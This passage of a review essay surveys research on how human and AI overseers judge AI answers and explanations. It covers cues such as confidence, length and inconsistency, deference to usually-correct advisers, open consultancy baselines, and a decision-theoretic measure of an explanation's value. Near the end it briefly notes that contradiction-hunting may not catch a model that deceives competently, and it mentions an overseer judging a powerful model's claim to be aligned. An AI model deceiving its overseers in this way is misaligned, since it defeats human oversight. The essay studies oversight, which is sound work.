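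In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, cues were available but often not detected. Half of the AI responses came with links to sources, which were mostly accurate and relevant, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when no sources were available. Kim and colleagues added links to right and wrong answers equally often, so the presence of links didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. Most of the benefit seems to have come from opening them, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

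Schlicker and colleagues also describe how one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next, for instance when a certifier awards a label or a colleague recommends a system. A cue can therefore look independent when it only repeats somebody else's reading of the same surface features. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) present an earlier model that separates a system's trustworthiness from the cues that communicate it. They recommend "expensive" cues, which are harder to fake because developers must spend resources to provide them.

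Schlicker and colleagues present the Trustworthiness Assessment Model as a conceptual framework and don't fit the lens model equation to any data. The model is also mainly about trust in a whole system, judged against each user's own standards. A novice might accept 85% accuracy from a diagnostic tool when an expert would want 95%. The correctness of a particular answer is a simpler hidden state, and we need evidence on particular cues to see how overseers judge it.

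### Confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran the clearest experiments on confidence. They asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia, and most participants lacked the specialist knowledge the exam questions required. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2, all now old.

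In some experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write several versions of each explanation, which opened by saying the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. For all three models, people's estimates rose substantially with each step up in stated confidence, so the utilisation of verbal confidence is high. Its validity in these experiments was roughly zero by design, because every question appeared about equally often with each wording.

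Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a world in which the wording was informative. They knew each model's internal confidence, which for exam questions was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They kept only people's estimates from cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, with "not sure" when it was low and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. They were using the same cue in the same way, but it had become valid. Hartwig and Bond's analysis of lying would lead us to expect this improvement.

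It didn't make the participants better at answering the exam questions, though. They recognised doubtful answers more often but didn't know what to put instead. That would be enough for an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer, but not for someone who has to give the right one.

It's less clear how valid a cue confidence is in ordinary AI answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. If ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d' of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for people. The models' internal confidence therefore contained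 useful information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey. The gap may be smaller in everyday use, because the study used questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence, which makes confidence more informative than it would be if it were nearly always high. Stated probabilities can be poor cues too, as they were on the LSAT problems that Cohen and colleagues gave to students.

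### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

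This is strong evidence that people use length, or something that comes with it, as a cue. A checker who read 100 words of reasoning should have learned more than nine words could convey. The evidence is weaker on the value of explanations in general, because the questions were too hard for most participants to check, and the researchers sometimes had the models write reasons to fit a chosen level of confidence.

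A more recent experiment suggests that length may have a more complicated effect. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge AI responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were right and seven had planted errors. By their estimates, the professionals accepted about 75% of the wrong responses when they were short, 46% when medium-length and 69% when long. Acceptance of right responses varied much less, between 72% and 81%.

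If this pattern is real, length isn't only a cue. People seem to have judged medium-length responses more accurately, perhaps because these give enough reasoning to check without being tedious to read. Simply preferring or distrusting medium-length responses would have shifted acceptance of right and wrong ones in the same direction. But the seven wrong responses were spread over three length categories, so each category contained only two or three of them. A couple of easily spotted errors among the medium-length responses could have produced the whole pattern. Friedman and colleagues also sorted existing responses by length instead of writing each one at several lengths, and they don't report how length related to correctness.

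Neither experiment establishes how valid length is as a cue in real AI answers, because Steyvers and colleagues fixed its validity at about zero and Friedman and colleagues did not measure it. We do know that people respond to length even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

### Inconsistency

There is more reason to expect contradiction to be a valid cue than length, because when two statements can't both be true, at least one is wrong. In the materials that Kim and colleagues used, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 explanations for right answers did, a correlation of about 0.38 between inconsistency and being wrong. All the inconsistent explanations supported wrong answers, but so did 9 of the 21 consistent ones. An overseer who rejected every inconsistent explanation and accepted the rest would have judged 15 of the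 24 answers correctly, or 62.5%.

People made some use of inconsistency as a cue. They agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not, and 19 participants wrote that contradictions led them to disagree with the AI. But a 14-point drop is small for a cue that was never misleading. Across right and wrong answers, the correlation between inconsistency and rejecting the answer was only about 0.09. In lie detection, by contrast, people responded to inconsistency much more strongly than its validity warranted.

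One possible reason is that people can hear hesitation and muddle in a speaker without trying, but a paragraph can contradict itself and still read fluently. Kim and colleagues thought most people could have noticed the contradictions, which were in responses of fewer than 180 words. In one response, the AI answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. These estimates are rough because only three explanations were inconsistent, and those three questions may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to consistency.

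The wrong responses in Friedman's experiment contradicted themselves too. The researchers changed the final conclusion of each one and left the reasoning before it intact. Some participants noticed, and one described "a switch at the end". But participants still accepted around half or more of the wrong responses, and an early look at their comments suggested that they often deferred to the conclusion instead of comparing it with the reasoning.

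Inconsistency is also a cue that can lead people to check an answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. One had to find out whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox, a file-storage company, was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked about the individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. The contradiction gave the participant a reason to start checking, even though it didn't show which date was right. A study that recorded only the final answer would have missed that step.

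Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish being sceptical of an AI response, verifying it and relying on it. By their classification, all 18 studies they reviewed examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. They also warn that false responses can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones. To the extent that this is true, fluency and confidence have little validity as cues, and overseers have to depend on features that make a possible error visible.

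### AI models as cue readers

When the overseer is a language model, researchers can look for cues in its internal activity as well as in its verdicts, whereas they can infer a human judge's use of cues only from verdicts. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model to a language model that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It adds an extra lens because the model first encodes the text's cues in its internal state and then turns that state into an answer. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity sometimes recover information, such as whether a statement is true, better than the model's own answers do, so a model can encode a cue and still fail to use it.

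*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) finds a similar gap in models' behavior. It uses 500 constructed scenarios to compare whether models can identify a cue when asked about it with how much the cue affects their judgments. A model's ability to identify a cue did not mean that the cue had a matching influence on its judgments. An AI judge may therefore correctly answer that an explanation contradicts itself, but not take the contradiction into account in its verdict.

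AI judges can also respond to cues that have no content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether well-written explanations of other models' predictions helped AI judges on five tasks. It reports no significant gain in accuracy on four of them, and on the fifth, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. In one task, a control with placebo text indicated that the judges' confidence rose because some text was present, regardless of what it said, which is a clear case of cue reading. People may not behave the same way, but the result matters wherever developers use AI judges.

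### What fitting the equation would take

No published study appears to have fitted the full lens model equation to overseers reading AI explanations. Of the closest applications, *Represented but misread* concerns who wrote a text, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models and organisations weigh the same cues in their decisions. The experiments on confidence, length and inconsistency each provide partial evidence on one or two cues, and none reports G, Re, Rs and C together.

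One obstacle is that the method needs many judgments from each person. Participants made an average of 88 in the studies Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, but only eight in Kim and colleagues' experiment and ten in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment. Steyvers and colleagues collected 40 per person and made their data public, so a researcher could score the explanations for further cues and try to fit a lens model.

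We can use the lens model equation to estimate how well the cues would have to predict correctness (Re). In the LSAT experiment, students who saw the model's explanations accepted its right and wrong answers at rates that imply a correlation of at least 0.41 between their verdicts and correctness. If the students relied only on cues, and a weighted sum captures how they combined them, Re must have been at least 0.41 even if they used the cues perfectly. If they used the cues only as well as the average person in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, Re must have been about 0.64.

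That would be high for length and tone, given that all the cues to lying together reached only 0.36. But it is well within the range for other judgments, and a single cue, inconsistency, reached 0.38 in the materials from Kim and colleagues. Scoring the LSAT explanations themselves would not settle the question, because there were only ten problems and a formula with several cues can fit ten answers quite well by chance.

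## The case that overseers defer to a usually correct adviser

Unlike an overseer who looks for cues in the explanation, one who defers relies mainly on who gave the answer, reasoning that the system is usually right and so is probably right this time. The system's track record is a kind of cue, but it is the same for every answer the system gives, so it can't help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

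If overseers mostly defer, explanations should lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, which lowers c and leaves d' unchanged. Advice without an explanation should also help them. They should defer most on the questions they know least about, and outperform the system only where they already had information the system lacked.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists study deference with a simple procedure. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The usual measure of how far the judge moved is the weight of advice:

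weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, learns that an adviser guessed 600 km, and settles on 450 km. They have moved 50 km of the 200 km between the two guesses, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it.

Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early experiments in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 later studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. On average, people who estimate quantities move about a third of the way towards the advice. If the adviser is as good as they are, they would usually do better to go halfway. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* attributes this discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.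 If that is correct, an explanation should make people follow advice more, whether or not its reasons are sound.

An average weight of a third could mean that everyone moves a third of the way toward the advice, or that a third of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these possibilities in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with over 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

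These results suggest that people resist advice too much to be called deferential, and Berger and colleagues found the same with AI advice. But an overseer usually chooses between options rather than estimating a quantity such as a distance, and Kämmer and colleagues report weaker evidence that people discount advice in choice tasks. In one such task, people forecasting whether a stock would rise or fall relied on advisers more than the advisers' records justified. Overseers also often see the AI's answer before forming their own, and Kämmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had made no initial estimate ended up closer to the adviser's.

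### What makes people follow advice

People give advice more weight when the task is difficult, probably because they are less sure of themselves. Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discount advice more. Confident advisers are more persuasive, and Sah (2013) notes that trusting them may have been reasonable in early studies, where confidence often went with accuracy. People also give more weight to advice from experts and to advice they had to pay for.

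*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) isolates the effect of an adviser's reputation in a large experiment. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000. They then saw advice and could revise their answer. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an AI and half from people. Participants changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from the source most of them considered better at the task. That source was AI for every task except detecting sarcasm.

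This advice helped even though it came without any explanation. On the paintings, participants were right about 66% of the time before the advice. Their accuracy rose by 7.1 points when they thought the advice came from people and by 11.8 points when they thought it came from an AI. The larger gain brought them to roughly the accuracy of the advice itself (77%). If an experiment compared people given both answers and explanations with people working alone, researchers could attribute a gain of this size to the explanations even if nobody had read them.

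Overseers often don't find out which answers were right, so they need another way to judge an adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, propose that people go by how often the adviser agrees with them when they feel sure. This is sensible up to a point, but an overseer who did this would come to trust a system for its answers to familiar questions, and might extend that trust to unfamiliar ones, where the system may be much less reliable.

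Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own opinion, but some of the later studies in Kämmer's review found that advice at an intermediate distance has the most influence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied beliefs instead of estimates. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21, before and after an AI said whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not. People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a belief they were almost certain of.

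That is surprising if people are weighing the advice against what they know. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever the true answer is. By Bayes' rule, someone who is 95% sure that a person is over 21 should fall to about 83% when the AI disagrees, a drop of 12 points. Someone who starts at 50% should fall to 20%, a drop of 30. Participants showed the opposite pattern, and it appeared both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Confident judgments, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hold on to, gave way more than uncertain ones. (Movement can grow with disagreement even while the weight of advice falls, because the weight is a fraction of the distance.)

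### What weight of advice leaves out

The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the true answer. Suppose two people each receive ten pieces of advice, five accurate and five badly wrong. One gives a weight of 0.4 to all ten. The other gives 0.8 to the accurate advice and 0 to the rest. Both have an average weight of 0.4, but only the second can tell good advice from bad. A researcher can see this difference only by calculating the weight separately for right and wrong advice, just as d' requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

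The measure also fails when the adviser agrees with the judge. If the initial estimate and the advice are both 400 km, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that such agreement makes people significantly more confident and can worsen their overconfidence. Agreement is dangerous for an overseer when both parties have made the same mistake, and weight of advice can't be used to detect this.

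### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Overseers can defer selectively, as in the rule that Recchia and colleagues think explains part of the gain in Bowman's experiment. Their evidence is that participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. In data from a replication with a stronger model, the gap was wider (3.61 against 5.80).

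The story questions partly test the other reading, that easy questions take fewer messages. Some story questions must also have been easier than others, yet participants sent almost the same number of messages when they were right (4.53) as when they were wrong (4.54). But the five-minute limit may have evened out the length of the conversations.

To calculate how much the rule could achieve, let k be the share of questions whose answers the overseer knows, a the model's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest.

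- The model alone scores ka + (1 − k)b.
- An overseer who follows the rule scores k + (1 − k)b.
- The gain over the model is therefore k(1 − a), the share of questions that the overseer knows and the model gets wrong.

Bowman and colleagues report that participants working alone scored 57.2% on exam questions with four options. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is about 0.57. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If it was equally accurate on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't, participants who answered what they knew and took the model's answer on the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Participants with the model scored 75.4%.

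So the rule could account for the whole gain. But the close match is partly coincidence, because questions that people get wrong probably tend to be harder for the model too. If the model was right on 80% of the questions people knew, it must have been right on only about 40% of the others, and the rule would give 66%. In that case, the remaining ten points must have come from something else participants did.

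The table shows what happens as models improve, for an overseer who knows 43% of the answers.

| The model's accuracy | Model alone | Overseer and model | Model's mistakes the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% on all questions | 57% | 76% | 43% |
| 90% on all questions | 90% | 94% | 43% |
| 100% on questions the overseer knows, 90% on the rest | 94% | 94% | 0% |

The second and third rows have the same combined accuracy, but in the third the overseer contributes nothing. Every remaining mistake is on a question where the overseer defers. This is why Recchia and colleagues don't count the rule as meaningful oversight.

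### What Bowman's participants said they did

Bowman and colleagues have a different explanation, based on transcripts and notes that participants shared. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question itself, and one wrote that this helped them avoid "getting primed into believing false answers". Participants also asked the model whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence the next answer.

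The message counts give this account some support. Someone who only wanted to copy the model's answer could have got it with one message, but participants sent four or five on average even when they ended up right. Long conversations could be associated with wrong answers because people cross-examined the model mainly on hard questions, where doing so might still have helped.

The story questions are better evidence for Bowman's explanation. Participants scored 48.6% alone, so they could work out about 31% of the answers in five minutes. The model scored 59.2% when asked directly. The rule would give participants about 72%, even assuming they could work out just as many answers while spending some of the five minutes chatting. With the model's help, they scored 76.8%. The rule could reach 77% if participants had drawn out the model's best performance, but Bowman and colleagues got that by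 generating 20 lines of reasoning per question and having another model choose among them. Participants also said they checked answers by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searching the story for a distinctive word it had used, and then reading the passage themselves.

On the exam questions, participants had no text to check the model's claims against. With the model's help, their average confidence rose by 26 points, to 80%, while their accuracy rose by only 18 points. On 84 questions, their combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), but it was right on only 81% of them.

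### Questions the overseers couldn't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would be little help. They chose two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The 192 participants answered four questions each and scored 55% before they had any help. They then chatted with GPT-3.5. The instructions included the techniques Bowman's participants had recommended, such as asking for specific facts and resetting the conversation. Half also read the model's argument for each of the two answers.

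| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and arguments for both answers | 73% |

People working with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read the two arguments did not do significantly worse than the model, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who hadn't read the arguments. In an exploratory comparison, they were more accurate than those people when the model was wrong.

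By design, the model was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, so participants would have scored 75% by always deferring to it. They scored 71%. Across all participants, the model gave 576 right answers and 192 wrong ones. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, and their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 100 of its right answers. They therefore accepted about 82% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones, a d' of about 0.6. They had some ability to tell the answers apart, but because most of the model's answers were right, they lost more by overruling it than they gained.

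Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which participants avoided the model's mistake. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so participants could have reached it by deferring. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways, or both. Bowman's techniques worked, but on only about a fifth of the model's mistakes in this experiment. The researchers also doubt that looking for contradictions would catch a model that deceived people competently or had consistent but false beliefs.

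These participants worked quickly (a median of about seven minutes per question) and couldn't look anything up. The main experiment removed both limits.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to each answer 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. Participants first gave a probability for each option. Next they read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave their final probabilities.

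Half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answer, consisting of six questions to research. The guidance didn't improve their accuracy. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model itself was right on 75% of the questions. One reason may be that the guidance was mediocre. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions the model got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

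On those 12 questions, participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers when they read them, and more confident still after researching them. This happened with and without guidance, and also in a second wave of the experiment, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Their comments suggest why. Several had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted this in its favour. One could not make sense of the legal material and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

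Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. This bias makes deference harder to correct, because people who might otherwise change their minds on seeing contrary evidence are less likely to find it or take it seriously. If people read good evidence without bias, research should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer.

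The evidence may not have been good, however. GPT-4 learned largely from the kind of text people find online, so it may have gone wrong on the same questions where the easily found pages are misleading. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether people who research the same 12 questions without knowing the AI's answer also move towards it. Participants also weren't completely credulous, because they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

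The extended version of the paper describes ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They scored 73% on average, the same as those who saw AI answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. If everyone in the main experiment had always deferred to the AI, they would all have scored 75%, so heavy deference would explain why their scores were close to that figure. Such deference would also mean that seeing the AI's answers raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, but the group of ten is too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

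### Open consultancy as a baseline

If people can gain this much by deferring, experiments on oversight need a baseline that includes the gain. In many studies, the baseline is consultancy in which the experimenters make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. An overseer who always defers to such a consultant scores 50%, so a new method can beat the baseline merely by making people defer less. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so an overseer who always defers is right as often as the AI is. The AI was right 75% of the time in both of Recchia's experiments, and neither intervention led people to beat that score.

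Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline because it is closer to real use, where a system mostly gives the answer it favours. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. They trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, which describes a stricter version in which developers train the consultant to convince the overseer. The model in their own experiments was hard to beat even without such training.

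Overall accuracy alone may be the wrong test of an oversight method, even though it is a demanding one. When a model is right 75% of the time, a method that helps people catch more of its mistakes can show no overall benefit if it also makes them doubt some of its right answers. Showing arguments for both sides seems to have helped mainly when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed. A comparison with open consultancy should therefore report accuracy separately for the consultant's right and wrong answers.

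Hiding the AI's answer from the overseer may not prevent deference. Recchia and colleagues point out that people can often guess what a system would say, and they call the resulting influence an implicit consultancy effect. In their example, an overseer must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, that is, to have the goals its developers intended. The overseer knows what the model will claim and has seen it be right about many other things. The overseer's employer may also be hoping the answer is yes.

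## The case that an explanation need only improve decisions

On the fourth view, an explanation is successful if people make better decisions with it, whether they checked the reasoning, read cues or just trusted the system more. People who answer what they know and defer to the AI on the rest can outscore both the AI and their own unaided performance without checking any arguments, and on this view that is not a problem.

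One argument for this view is that we don't hold human experts to a stricter standard. In the lens model's terms, a doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is reading cues, and patients rarely object if the diagnoses are right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note that people judge better when someone directs them to a few relevant features, such as a subset of diagnostic cues, and suggest that AI explanations could direct people in the same way.

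Another argument is that an explanation can be sound, and therefore useful, without being faithful. For example, a published proof rarely shows how the mathematician found the theorem.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) express the idea mathematically in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it improves expected performance on a specified decision, and they regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. They don't claim that cue reading is as safe as checking.

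### What an explanation could be worth

The framework starts from a decision problem. It has a state the decision-maker can't see (such as whether an AI's answer is right), a set of actions (such as accepting or rejecting the answer), a score for each combination of action and state, and a joint distribution over the state and everything the decision-maker can observe.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows this distribution perfectly, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If the agent sees a signal V, its expected score is

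R(V) = E[ max over actions a of E[u(a, s) | V] ]

Here u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s. Nobody who sees only V can do better on average, so R(V) is a ceiling. The baseline, R(∅), is the agent's score when it knows only how common each state is. Let X be the details of the case and A the decisions that people make without the explanation. The framework defines three values:

- The *theoretical value*, R(X) − R(∅), is the most anyone could gain by using the details of each case instead of treating all cases alike.
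- The *human-complementary value*, R(X) − R(A), is the part of that gain which people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the average score of people who receive the explanation minus the average score of people who don't.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and an overseer scores a point for each correct verdict. The model's explanations sound confident for 80 answers, of which 64 are right. They sound hesitant for the other 20, of which 6 are right.

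| Who judges, and from what | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal agent who knows only the model's overall accuracy | 70 |
| Ideal agent who sees only whether the explanation sounds confident | 78 |
| Ideal agent who sees the question and the answer | 95 |
| Person who sees the question and the answer | 74 |
| Person who also sees the explanation | 79 |

The theoretical value is 25 points. The human-complementary value is 21, if an ideal agent could do no better with the person's verdicts than follow them. The behavioural value is 5, so the explanation produced about a quarter of the possible 21-point improvement.

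The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before recruiting anyone. If it is close to zero, they have no reason to expect any explanation to help. In a medical example about whether to order a biopsy, Guo and colleagues put the value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score.

### Why an ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

Proposition 1 in the paper is that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the case and the model's prediction. With Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation:

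R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proposition assumes that the explanation is a function of the model's inputs and its prediction. An agent who has both could therefore work out the explanation, so seeing it written down would not change the agent's beliefs. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can derive one signal from another without knowing anything more about the state, the derived signal can't support better decisions than the original. The inputs and prediction determine the explanation, and an agent who has all three can ignore the explanation, so the agent can decide equally well with or without it. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing if the agent has all the model's inputs.

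This is less damaging to explanations than it sounds, because the ideal agent has unlimited reasoning power. Such an agent would learn nothing from a finished three-colouring of a large map, but anyone else would find it helpful. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation assumes they fall short of the ideal, and they describe two ways this can happen. Some people extract only a blurred version of the information in the case, and an explanation may be easier for them to use. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation may help them decide when to adopt the model's prediction.

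Someone who knows nothing about how cases or predictions relate to the truth, like the alien in Chen and Feng's example, gains nothing from an explanation unless it provides that information directly, for instance by giving the probability that the prediction is correct. So explanations can help people who know something relevant but can't make full use of it, which describes most overseers.

Language models don't always meet the proposition's condition. A model that searches the web or opens a file the overseer can't see may put new information into its explanation, so even an ideal agent could learn from it. Facts the model memorised in training wouldn't teach the ideal agent anything, because the framework assumes that agent already fully knows how cases relate to the truth.

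### What the explanation reveals on its own

Guo and colleagues split the theoretical value into two parts:

R(X) − R(∅) = [R(Z) − R(∅)] + [R(X) − R(Z)]

The first part, the *independent value*, is what the explanation alone reveals about the state. The second, the *contextual value*, is what the case itself can still add. In the invented example, where the explanations' only feature is their tone, the independent value is 8 points and the contextual value is 17.

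Guo and colleagues don't relate this split to cue reading and checking, but the two distinctions are similar. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a list of turns revealed almost nothing without the maze, so nearly all its value was contextual. When wrong paths turned blue, the colour alone revealed the mistake, so the value became independent.

The match is imperfect, though. On the Brazil question, the participant who did the division was checking the reasoning, but the explanation's value was independent because both figures came from the explanation. Contextual value can also come from cues. If a model is often wrong about arithmetic, an overseer can distrust its answers to arithmetic questions without following any argument. Both values also describe what an ideal agent could extract, not what a real overseer attends to, which might be only the tone.

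The split also leads Guo and colleagues to disagree with Fok and Weld, who hold that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues respond that verifiability matches usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the state. A summary of the model's accuracy reveals little about any one case, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, it can prompt people to use their own knowledge. This is a good counterexample to the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim, but Guo and colleagues seem to define verifying too narrowly when they equate it with reading the truth off the explanation. For example, a path through a maze reveals little by itself, but people can easily check it against the walls.

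### Whether explanations have improved decisions

Judged only by whether they improve decisions, explanations have a mixed record. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. They describe it as covering 370 studies, but the paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reports 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

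The framework can help explain such failures. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own decisions had already captured most of what the explanations could reveal, so the explanations could add little.

They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people do badly without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). These ranges overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. Judged by decisions alone, random highlighting was a success. But if it worked by making people follow the model more, it would have made their decisions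 worse with a less accurate model.

A third test is closer to AI oversight. A language model stood in for a human auditor and had to work out whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described the most important features in the audited model's internal activity. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but adding them raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and adding five raised it by 4. The explanations were informative but the auditor made little use of them, a problem that needs a different remedy than uninformative explanations do.

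Berger and colleagues think the 2024 meta-analysis missed the effect of learning. They reanalysed the same 74 papers, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people saw explanations but never learned which answers were right, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw explanations and also received feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. No experiment in the sample varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

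If feedback does help, it may simply teach people which features of an explanation go with right answers. That would be cue reading, which defenders of this view would not object to. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that this kind of feedback improves people's use of cues.

The newest figures are more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Greater deference to the AI could also produce this gain. In the smaller set of results that included the AI's score alone, people working with AI still did worse on average than the better of the person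 alone and the AI alone.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

In Guo's framework, accepting an answer and predicting what the system will do next are decision problems with different states. A sound explanation is enough for accepting an answer, so faithfulness should matter mainly for predicting the system's behavior.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a modified version. The volunteers then read the model's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanation always came second, so even the small gain in accuracy might partly reflect a second look at the question.

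The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was small. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the new question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions because of such details. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations were faithful.

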